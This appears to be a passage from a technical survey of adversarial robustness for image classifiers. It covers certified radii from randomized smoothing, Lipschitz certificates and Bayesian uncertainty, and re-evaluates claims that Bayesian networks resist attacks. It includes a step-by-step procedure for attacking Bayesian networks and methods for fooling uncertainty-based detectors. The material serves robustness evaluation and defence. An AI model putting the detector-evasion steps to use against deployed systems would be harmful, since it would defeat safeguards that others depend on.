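Certified accuracy at stated radii avoids most of these problems. Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius first and then reporting the best result over all values of $\sigma$. The table follows this approach for the methods in their main comparison, presented at ICML 2025, and also includes Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results.

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, 2019 |
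|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.3% | 55.8% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 38.9% | 44.0% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 20.6% | 27.0% | 19% |
| 3.0 | not reported | 20.4% | 12% |

Better training has added about 7 or 8 points on ImageNet at every radius. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, so their figures have a standard error of up to about 2 points. The table compares training methods and does not record the best results from larger models. Each row may also come from a different network, so a developer can't expect one deployed model to match the whole column. The full curve for a single $\sigma$ is more informative about how one model performs across radii.

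When studies use different numbers of draws, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of $p_A$ across images instead. A network that has more images with $p_A$ above each threshold from 0.5 to 1 is better, regardless of the number of draws.

Certified accuracy is most useful alongside accuracy under attack, because the true robust accuracy lies between the two, as *LiST* (2026) notes. Both tests have to use the same smoothed classifier, norm and radius, since an attack on the base network would provide little evidence about the smoothed one. The attack should average gradients over many noise draws, or it may fail only because the gradient is noisy. A report also needs to state $\sigma$, the number of draws, $\alpha$ and the number of test images, and to count abstentions as errors.

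### Mistakes and shortcuts

A formula for the radius is valid only for the probabilities in its proof. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) found that AuditVotes, which filters the noisy copies before counting votes, computed its certificate from the vote shares among the copies that passed the filter. The proof uses shares of all the copies. Suppose 60% of copies pass and get the right label, 10% pass and get a wrong one, and the filter discards the other 30%. The right class then has 86% of the counted votes, which gives a radius of $1.07\sigma$. The shares of all copies, 0.6 and 0.1, give the correct radius of $0.77\sigma$. On the released CIFAR-10 model, the most common label was also right less often with the filter (76.0% of test images) than without it (78.7%).

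Other researchers try to avoid the sampling by training a second network to predict the radius. In the error analysis of *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for 19% to 23% of test images, and too large by about 30% on average in those cases. Such predictions are estimates and do not certify a radius. *RRISE* corrects its predictions with conformal calibration, which uses a separate set of images to choose a safety margin. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also offers certificates that need less computation and have "marginal" guarantees. These guarantees limit how often the radius is wrong across inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. They are weaker than certifying each input separately, because they may fail much more often on inputs that someone has selected.

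Lin and colleagues replace the noisy runs with a formula. They approximate the network's features as linear around the input, fit a probability distribution to the resulting class scores and sample from that distribution. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. They present the result as a formal certificate, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real network. The linear approximation requires small noise, but noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a norm of about 14 on CIFAR-10. A tester should compare these radii with sampled ones before relying on them.

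### Lipschitz and interval certificates

Smoothing works for any classifier, but its guarantee is probabilistic and each prediction takes many runs of the classifier. A Lipschitz certificate avoids both problems by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. If the scores move by at most $L$ times the L2 distance that the input moves, and the top score leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, the prediction can't change within a radius of $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$. With $m = 1$ and $L = 1$, the radius is about 0.71. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales $m$ and $L$ by the same factor, so the radius doesn't change.

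A good value of $L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' individual limits gives a valid $L$, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each give 1,024, and the radius falls to 0.0007. Designers therefore build networks whose layers preserve distances, so that $L$ is 1 for the whole network. This restricts what the network can learn, and such models long did poorly on large datasets. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained models of this type with one to two billion weights and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz models. Accuracy was still improving as the models grew.

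Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certified networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Their method was about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates. Unlike smoothing, it is fast enough for real-time use, taking less than 0.1 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Interval certificates suit L-infinity budgets best because they bound a box directly, so nothing is lost in conversion. The network needs special training to keep the intervals from growing too wide. Jung and Szyller trained a ResNet-18 with a method that combines intervals with tighter linear bounds, raising the certified budget gradually from zero to 8/255 over the first half of training. They then tested each image at a fixed list of budgets up to 16/255 and recorded the largest one they could certify. For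 an existing network that can't be redesigned or retrained with such bounds, smoothing is usually the only practical way to get a certificate, and the network must still handle noise well.

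## What Bayesian model uncertainty measures, and why it was expected to help

Randomized smoothing averages a network's answers over noisy copies of the input. A Bayesian neural network instead averages over weights drawn from the posterior. Its prediction for an input $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y\mid x,w_s),$$

where $D$ is the training data and $w_1,\dots,w_S$ are the sampled weights. An average of 50% for "cat" can come from samples that are all undecided or from samples that are nearly certain but contradict one another. Only the contradictory samples show that the data have left the relevant weights undetermined, so researchers measure disagreement separately.

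### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The usual measure starts from entropy, $\mathcal{H}[p]=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$. With two classes, it runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 0.693 for an even split. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, use the following split of the averaged prediction's entropy:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathcal{H}\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{I}(y;w\mid x,D)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

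Expected data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual samples' predicted probabilities. The rest of the total uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much we expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label. It is zero when every sample gives the same probabilities. The table shows the split for two samples.

| Probability of "cat" in each sample | Total | Expected data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
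|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 gives a result like the one in the middle row, however much data the network was trained on. A detector based on total entropy would flag this harmless image, so Smith and Gal consider mutual information more suitable for finding adversarial inputs.

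Expected data uncertainty can't be negative, so model uncertainty can't exceed the total, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Attacks usually raise the probability of a wrong class, which eventually lowers this entropy. If an attacker raises the averaged probability of the wrong class to 99% in a two-class problem, model uncertainty is at most 0.056 nats. Smith and Gal point out this weakness themselves.

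*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites earlier work showing that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. If the samples' probabilities for "cat" are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, mutual information is only 0.193, less than a third of its value for samples at 99% and 1%. The alternative the paper describes, the variance of a class's probability across samples, ranks these two cases the same way (0.083 and 0.240), so it doesn't remove this objection. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) add that the split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty is a modelling convention. The same variability can count as data uncertainty in one model and model uncertainty in another with different input features.

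### Approximating the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most accurate method in common use. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its path with many gradient steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. In the long run this produces exact samples from the posterior, but it takes a huge amount of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialised processors to run HMC on a ResNet with roughly 270,000 weights, and a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Even then, some weights had clearly different distributions in separate runs, although the predictions were mostly similar.

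Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances to approximate the posterior. It doubles the number of parameters to train and ignores correlations between weights. Suppose the true posterior for two weights has a standard deviation of 10 in the direction where one grows as the other shrinks, and 0.7 in the direction where both grow together. The best mean-field approximation has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, which is ten times too small where the weights are most uncertain. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, such approximations also usually cover only one of the many separate regions of weights that fit the data.

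Dropout sampling takes much less work. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, and dropout sampling keeps doing so at prediction time and compares the outputs of several passes. The dropout rate therefore affects both training and the size of the uncertainty. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) found "holes" in dropout's uncertainty on MNIST, which were regions far from the training images where its mutual information was zero but HMC's was not.

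The Laplace approximation can turn a trained network into a Bayesian one. It places a Gaussian at the trained weights, with covariance $\Sigma=H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the negative log posterior. For a network with a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries, so practical versions approximate it or treat only the last layer as uncertain. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes a further simplification that treats the network's output as linear in the weights. An output score then has variance $d^\top\Sigma d$, where $d$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. For a linear classifier, $d$ is the input $x$.

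A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, isn't designed to approximate the posterior. Yet Izmailov and colleagues found that its predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference. Claims about "Bayesian" robustness should therefore specify which approximation was used.

### Posterior noise compared with other weight changes

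Sampling from a posterior perturbs the weights, so it may look like another robustness test. But its noise is smallest where a worst-case test would look. Under the Laplace approximation, noise along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $h$ has variance $1/h$. The average rise in the negative log posterior from that direction is

$$\tfrac12\,h\cdot\frac1h=\tfrac12,$$

whatever the value of $h$. Steep directions get little noise and flat directions get a lot, so each contributes half a unit.

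Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures of 10,000 and 1. The table compares changes of the same typical length, about 1.

| Weight change | Typical size in the steep direction | Typical size in the flat direction | Rise in negative log posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace posterior | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal noise in both directions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2,500 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 5,000 |

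A worst-case search moves the weights along the steep direction, where a change of length 1 is 100 posterior standard deviations. Good predictions from every posterior sample therefore don't show that a network is robust to worst-case weight changes. Conversely, adding equally strong noise to all weights measures the network's sensitivity to that noise, not how uncertain the weights remain given the data.

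For a million weights, half a unit per direction adds up to 500,000 units. Most of that may come from the prior's penalty, which is part of the negative log posterior along with the training loss. If the data determine 10,000 directions and the prior alone limits the rest, the training loss accounts for about 5,000 units, or 0.1 per example for 50,000 examples.

Real networks often do much worse than this when they use weights sampled from a Laplace posterior. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, attributes the problem to noise that is misaligned with the weight changes that leave the network's function the same. The earlier network with two layers of one weight each is a simple example. With both weights equal to 1, the curvature is zero in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls, so only the prior limits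 the noise there. But the weights that keep the output at 1 lie on a curve, $w_1w_2=1$, and the noise moves the weights along a straight line. A move of length 1 lowers the output to 0.5, and a move of length 2 to −1.

Treating the network as linear in the weights avoids this error, because a weight direction with no first-order effect on the output then has no effect at all. The thesis also proposes a simpler posterior. It adds equal noise in all weight directions that leave the training outputs unchanged to first order, and no noise in any other direction. The steepest direction therefore gets exactly zero noise.

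### Replacing the expected loss by a maximum

Bayesian training and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) both look for weights with low loss nearby, but they treat the neighbourhood differently. Let $\ell$ be the training loss and let the approximate posterior be a Gaussian with mean $m$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight. With a Gaussian prior, the Bayesian objective for the mean is

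$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\ell(m+\nu)+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert m\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the prior. SAM with weight decay replaces the expectation by $\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert_2\le\rho}\ell(m+\nu)$.

Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, proved that the two are connected. They treat the expected negative loss as a function of the Gaussian's parameters and replace it by the highest convex function that never exceeds it. Computing that function requires finding the Gaussian with the largest average of a certain quantity. An average can't exceed the largest single value, and a very narrow Gaussian centred on the worst point comes as close to it as one likes, so the average turns into a maximum. The expected loss becomes

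$$\max_{\nu}\Big[\ell(m+\nu)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\nu\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The penalty on long changes replaces SAM's fixed limit $\rho$. If the loss has gradient $g$ near $m$, the change that maximises the penalised loss has length $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert_2$, so it grows with the variance. Every SAM objective has the same minimisers as some relaxed Bayesian objective, provided that SAM's worst change has length $\rho$ at the solution.

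Under this theorem, SAM is a method for finding the centre of a Gaussian whose width is fixed in advance. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary Bayesian inference protects against worst-case weight changes, because the maximum appears only after the relaxation. It also applies only to changes in weights, not inputs.

Möllenhoff and Khan then extended SAM to learn a separate variance for each weight. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 95.7% with SAM to 96.2% and cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 1.3% to 0.5%. They describe the connection as a new path to robustness, but these experiments measured performance on ordinary test images.

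### The idealised model with no adversarial examples

Model uncertainty was expected to help detect attacks because adversarial images were thought to lie away from the natural images a network trains on. Posterior samples must agree on the training images but can extrapolate differently elsewhere, so they should disagree about an adversarial image.

Gal and Smith turned this idea into a proof. They count an input as adversarial only if the network classifies it confidently, for example with a probability above 90%. Their idealised network has to meet two conditions:

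- It gives probability 1 to the correct label of every training input, and of every transformed version that keeps the same label, such as a shifted image. Since the output is continuous, each of these inputs has a ball around it in which the prediction stays correct and confident.
- Everywhere outside these balls, model uncertainty exceeds 0.325, the entropy of a prediction split 90% to 10%.

Total entropy is at least as large as model uncertainty, so outside the balls no class can have a probability above 90%. All confident predictions are therefore inside the balls, where they are correct.

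The condition on transformations lets the network recognise new inputs instead of rejecting everything unfamiliar. Gal and Smith illustrate it with two classes that form concentric spheres. A network whose output doesn't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the other points on both. For photographs, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label.

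The proof is valid, but its condition on uncertainty assumes most of what a defender would like to prove. Gal and Smith say that their proof is not an existence proof, and that a real network's uncertainty may rise too slowly. The balls can also be smaller than any useful perturbation budget. Outside them, an attacker can still make the network choose a wrong label with 80% confidence, or make it so uncertain that it rejects an ordinary image. The theorem is therefore about recognising unreliable predictions, and it does not guarantee correct answers outside the balls. Gal and Smith also report supporting experiments, mostly on small images.

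### Gradients that cancel on average

Another argument concerns the averaged prediction. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, and the second is zero in every training example. The data provide no evidence about the second weight, so its posterior equals its prior, for example a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single trained network might have a weight of 1 on that input. If its score is 4, an attacker can lower it to −6 by changing the second input from 0 to −10.

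In the Bayesian average, positive and negative values of the second weight are equally likely, so their gradients cancel. After the same change, the samples' scores still average 4 but have a standard deviation of 10. The averaged probability of the correct class falls from 98% to about 65%, but the predicted label stays the same. Bayesian averaging should work this way, making predictions harder to change and attacks detectable from the disagreement among samples.

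Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved a general version for infinitely wide networks with independent Gaussian priors on the weights. If the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space, then with any amount of data, the posterior average of the input gradient has no component perpendicular to that subspace at any input within it. The component along the subspace also vanishes, but only once the network has enough data to bring the loss to zero everywhere in the subspace. An attack that follows the averaged gradient from a clean input then has no direction to move in.

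The proof makes demanding assumptions, since the average has to be over the true posterior, not an approximation, and the data have to lie in a linear subspace, which natural images don't. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to roughly cancel on a curved surface if only nearby training points affect a prediction. They also stress that the gradients vanish only on average, so each sampled network can still have a large gradient. Their proof covers only gradient-based attacks.

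Bortolussi and colleagues measured the cancellation on a small regression problem whose data lie on a line in the plane. For Bayesian networks trained with HMC at one of three noise settings, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was 0.056 with 16 hidden neurons and 0.013 with 512. Ordinary training gave 0.434 and 0.123. Greater width reduced the gradient for both, and the Bayesian networks had much smaller gradients, but not zero. They acknowledge that a small gradient can still be enough for an attack that uses only its sign.

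Another reason the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness is that a zero gradient at a clean image describes only the effect of infinitely small changes, while an attacker can use the whole budget. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget. That point is almost certainly outside the data's subspace, where the theorem doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues dispute that Bayesian networks are inherently robust, but they accept the theory as correct.

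### A reflection that leaves the uncertainty unchanged

A linear classifier shows why disagreement among posterior samples need not reveal an attack. In the earlier example, the input $x$ has 10,000 coordinates, a norm of 100 and a score of 2. Suppose the posterior over the weights is Gaussian with mean $m$, where $\lVert m\rVert_2=1$, and the weights are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Across posterior samples, the score $w\cdot x$ then has mean 2 and standard deviation $0.01\times100=1$.

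The attacker replaces $x$ with its mirror image across the decision boundary:

$$x'=x-2(m\cdot x)\,m=x-4m.$$

The change has norm 4, only 4% of the input's norm. Reflection preserves length, so $x'$ also has norm 100. Its score has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the distribution of scores is an exact mirror image of the original.

| Input | Prediction | Total entropy | Expected data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
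|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Cat", 84% | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Moved by 2, onto the boundary | Tie, 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Moved by 4 | "Dog", 84% | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The label is now wrong, and a measure computed from the samples' probabilities can detect the error only if it treats the two classes differently. Uncertainty rises near the boundary, so a detector might catch an attacker who stops there, but it would miss one who moves the input well past the boundary.

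Averaging over the weights doesn't move the boundary either. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a Gaussian centred at the trained weights keeps the original boundary of a two-class network, if the output is approximately linear in the weights. The probability of the positive class is approximately the logistic function of

$$\frac{f_\mu(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,d^\top\Sigma d}},$$

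where $f_\mu(x)$ is the trained network's score. The denominator is always positive, so uncertainty can weaken a prediction but can't reverse it. The shortest perturbation that changes the label is therefore the same as before.

The posterior notices the reflection only if the variance $d^\top\Sigma d$ changes. For the linear classifier, let $b=x-2m$ be the point where the attacker crosses the boundary. The variance of the score changes by

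$$x'^\top\Sigma x'-x^\top\Sigma x=-8\,m^\top\Sigma\,b.$$

The change can be zero even when the variances are unequal. This happens when $m$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, because $b$ is perpendicular to $m$. If $m^\top\Sigma b$ is positive, the variance falls and the network becomes more confident in the wrong label than it was in the right one.

Model uncertainty would rise under an attack that relies on weights the data have barely determined. Suppose the model has only two inputs, with $x=(20,0)$ and mean weights $m=(0.1,0.995)$, so the score is again 2. The training data vary widely along the first input but hardly at all along the second, so the two weights, which are independent, have standard deviations of 0.05 and 1. The attack still moves the input by 4, mostly along the second input. The standard deviation of the score rises from 1 to about 4.1, confidence falls from 84% to about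 67%, and model uncertainty rises from 0.05 to almost 0.4.

The attacker can avoid the rise in spread by changing the first input instead, but must then move it by about 32 to reach a score of −2. With the posterior, an attack in this case must be eight times as large to go unnoticed. The benefit depends on the shortest route to a wrong label passing through a direction with little data, and on the approximate posterior being wide there.

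A posterior over only the last layer can miss some changes even in unfamiliar directions. For each class score, $d$ then consists of the features that the earlier layers compute with fixed weights. If an altered cat image produces the same features as a typical dog image, the network gives it the same label, confidence and model uncertainty as the dog image, however unnatural the alteration is.

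## Attacking a Bayesian network's predictions and uncertainty

An attacker can try to change a Bayesian network's averaged prediction, its uncertainty, or both. Tests of these attacks are easy to get wrong because standard attack software is designed for one fixed network. Feng and colleagues found faulty attacks in the code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness. After they corrected the attacks, almost none of the robustness was left.

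### Which loss to attack

Let $p_s(x)$ be the probability that posterior sample $s$ gives to the true label. The network predicts from the average of these probabilities, so an attacker should raise the loss of the average,

$$-\ln\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s} p_s(x)\Big), \qquad\text{instead of the average loss,}\qquad \frac1S\sum_{s}\big(-\ln p_s(x)\big).$$

The average loss is at least as large as the loss of the average, so an attack can push it very high without changing the predicted label. Suppose three samples give the correct class, "cat", probabilities of 99%, 99% and 0.1%, and the only other class is "dog". The average loss is high, at 2.31, but the averaged probability of "cat" is 66%, so the predicted label is still correct.

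The gradients differ too. If the samples are equally sensitive to the input, the gradient of the average loss weights each sample by $1-p_s$, so the sample that is already wrong gets about 100 times the weight of each correct one. The gradient of the loss of the average weights each sample by $p_s(1-p_s)$, so each correct sample gets about ten times the weight of the wrong one. This gradient is far more useful to the attacker, who has to change a correct sample to flip the label. Averaging the samples' gradients, as some papers did, is the same as attacking the average loss.

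### The attack in order

The steps below follow the recommendations of Feng and colleagues, with some additions.

1. Draw several posterior samples at every step of the attack. They used ten per step, and 100 for the final prediction, and found that more per step were unnecessary. An attack computed on a single sample may fool only that sample.

2. Keep the random parts of the network on, including dropout, but fix the normalization layers. If batch normalization uses statistics from the current batch, an image's uncertainty depends on the other images in the batch. A detector can then appear to work because the tester ran clean and adversarial images in separate batches.

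3. Apply the softmax function only once. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and attack software usually applies it to whatever the network outputs. A Bayesian network already outputs probabilities, so the software flattens them. With ten classes, a probability of 100% becomes 23%. The cross-entropy can then only lie between 1.46 and 2.46, so a loss that never leaves this range is a sign of the error.

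4. Watch the gradients, which can vanish if the scores are very large. Dividing the scores by a constant during the attack fixes this, but the final test has to use the original network.

5. Enlarge the budget until the network breaks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same grey, so accuracy above chance means that the attack is at fault. The tester can then attack one network with weights fixed at a posterior sample, or several such networks, and try the resulting images on the full average. AutoAttack is another option if PGD fails.

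6. Attack the uncertainty as well. In the two-stage attack that Feng and colleagues call PGD+, the first 40 steps attack the prediction and the next 40 lower the uncertainty, within the same budget around the original image. The attack uses the network's own prediction as the label, so it doesn't need the true one. They found it stronger than 80 steps against the prediction alone, or 80 steps against a weighted sum of the two goals.

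### Re-evaluating the claims

The most striking corrections concern MNIST networks from a 2020 paper by Carbone and colleagues and its extension by Bortolussi and colleagues. The attack code averaged gradients, applied softmax twice and produced zero gradients for many images because the scores were very large. The table compares the reported and corrected robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

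| Inference method | Attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Fast gradient sign | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Mean-field variational inference | Fast gradient sign | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Mean-field variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrections undermine these experiments but not the theory of cancelling gradients, which Feng and colleagues accept.

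At a smaller budget of 0.1, Bortolussi and colleagues' Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network for MNIST resisted PGD on 86.4% of images, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary network. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because they again attacked using the expected gradient, computed over 50 posterior samples. PGD also did barely better than the one-step attack, which the network resisted on 87.6% of images. That could mean the network is robust or that PGD got little useful information from the gradients. They also found an advantage against an attack that uses no gradients, which is better evidence of robustness, although such attacks are often weaker. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks in their own tests at smaller budgets.

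Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their evaluation attacked only one randomly chosen posterior sample and applied the softmax twice. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, which moved every pixel from one edge of the perturbation budget to the other. Fixing all three errors lowered robust accuracy on MNIST from 11.38% to 4.22% at a budget of 0.16, and from 3.64% to 0.04% at 0.3. Code from a 2021 paper on certified training for Bayesian networks averaged gradients and also applied the softmax twice. It gave a robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but Feng and colleagues would expect about 6%.

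They then trained their own networks: a four-layer convolutional network on the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' accuracy under 40-step PGD. Function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of over its weights alone.

| Method | MNIST, budget 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.57% | 6.73% | not tested |
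| Dropout sampling | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

All of these are below the 10% that random guessing would achieve. A weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, would have given a misleading result on CIFAR-10, where function-space inference kept 43.85% accuracy under it and the ordinary network only 23.95%. Papers still rely on this one-step test. For example, *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) uses it to argue that a Bayesian method that needs fewer computing resources is more robust on CIFAR-10. The comparison may hold for one-step attacks, but it is weak evidence of robustness to PGD.

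The results are less conclusive for exact Bayesian inference. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had only about 100,000 weights. Its sampler drew 200 samples of 20 gradient steps each, and those 4,000 steps are far fewer than Izmailov and colleagues used for a single sample. The run may have covered only a small part of the posterior. Nobody has tested a large network with thorough sampling against these attacks.

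### Detecting attacks by their uncertainty

A network that gives wrong answers could still be safe if its uncertainty about them were high. Feng and colleagues tested this with selective prediction, in which the network gives no answer when its uncertainty is above a threshold. They mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images, rejected those with the highest uncertainty, and measured accuracy on the rest. The score is the average accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

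Suppose the network gets every clean image right and every adversarial image wrong. Rejecting images at random then gives a score of 50%. Feng and colleagues put complete failure, where the network rejects all the clean images first, at 12.5% and perfect detection at 87.5%, assuming that accuracy changes linearly as the rejection rate rises to 50%. But if the network rejects a fraction $r$ of the images, all of them clean, accuracy on the rest is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$, which is not linear. The exact limits are therefore about 15.3% and 84.7%, so the worst scores are even closer to complete failure than the 12.5% figure suggests.

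The experiment also compares random and worst-case changes of matched size. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, equal to the attack's L-infinity budget. Before clipping, its L2 norm on a 784-pixel MNIST image is about 8.4, the same as that of an attack that moves every pixel by 0.3. These are the scores on MNIST.

| Method | Gaussian noise | Fast gradient sign | PGD | Two-stage attack |
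|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.95% | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% |
| Dropout sampling | 99.97% | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.98% | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% |
| Function-space variational inference | 98.84% | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% |

The scores under noise can approach 100% because the network still labels most noisy images correctly, so they are not evidence that it detected the noise. The one-step scores are also high partly because many of those attacks failed to change the label.

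PGD fooled three of the four detectors without targeting the uncertainty, probably because it pushed many images well past the decision boundary. For dropout sampling, the two-stage attack did slightly less damage than plain PGD, so a tester should run both and report whichever result is worse for the network.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had modest success on MNIST, where it stayed above chance, but not on Fashion-MNIST, where it scored 41.30% under the two-stage attack. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. That is fair for a security measure, but it leaves out a sizeable difference between Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the approximations that need less computation.

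They also re-examined the dropout detector of Smith and Gal, who had tested it on photographs of cats and dogs. The original code left batch normalization in training mode and applied the softmax twice. It also clipped noisy images to the range 0 to 1, although their pixel values ran up to 255. The clipping made all the noisy images nearly alike and gave them low model uncertainty, so the detector accepted them and rejected the clean and adversarial images. With the errors fixed, detection was no better than chance, and model uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. A stronger attack first made the network misclassify images with dropout off, then lowered the uncertainty with dropout on. It cut accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

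Claims of strong detection need as much scrutiny as claims of robust classification. Tramèr proved in 2022 that a good enough detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation.

### Attacks on uncertainty alone

Many developers use Bayesian uncertainty to recognise inputs unlike the training data. An attacker can defeat this check without making the network mislabel any ordinary image. Feng and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST clothing, which a digit classifier can only label wrongly, and attacked only the clothing images to lower their uncertainty. Average selective accuracy, which measures accuracy on the images a network does not reject as uncertain, fell from about 84% to 47% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and to between 15% and 20% for the other methods. Networks trained with those other methods mostly rejected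 the digits and kept the clothing.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents two attacks designed from the start to target uncertainty. In the first, the attacker chooses a target $G$ for any average $\mu(x')$ over the predictive distribution, such as the mean or the expected profit from a decision, and lowers $(\mu(x')-G)^2$. The gradient is $2(\mu(x')-G)\nabla\mu(x')$, and the attacker has to estimate both $\mu(x')-G$ and $\nabla\mu(x')$ by sampling. The attack uses separate samples for each, because shared samples would give correlated errors and bias the product. The second attack moves the whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker chooses.

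One experiment tested whether the entropy of a small Bayesian network's predictions could separate digits from images of letters. The network was trained on MNIST with variational inference. Attacks with an L2 norm of only 0.5 raised the entropy on digits enough to make it nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder but also worked. Raising uncertainty can be an attack in itself, since a system that refuses uncertain inputs would then refuse ordinary ones.

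The attacker doesn't need full access to the model. In a regression example, Arce and colleagues altered the measured properties of a wine to raise its predicted value from about 1.4 to a target of 3. An attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. When the attacker had only a third of the training data, the prediction typically ended up 0.73 from the target, so the attack still moved it more than halfway.

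### Noise inside the network

Some researchers still find that randomness inside a network makes it harder to attack. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and added Gaussian noise to the activations of one layer. They gave the noise the same correlations as the changes that attacks cause in that layer, then retrained the later layers. The noise poses the same problem for a tester as a posterior would. The table shows accuracy at an attack strength of 0.16. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square is an attack that uses no gradients.

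| Attack | Correlated noise | Equal, independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 50% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Square | 75% | 59% | 6% |

Part of the checklist gives encouraging results. The iterative attacks did more damage than the one-step attack, and the gradient-based attacks did more than the gradient-free one. We would expect the opposite if the gradients were useless. Accuracy also kept falling as the attacks grew stronger.

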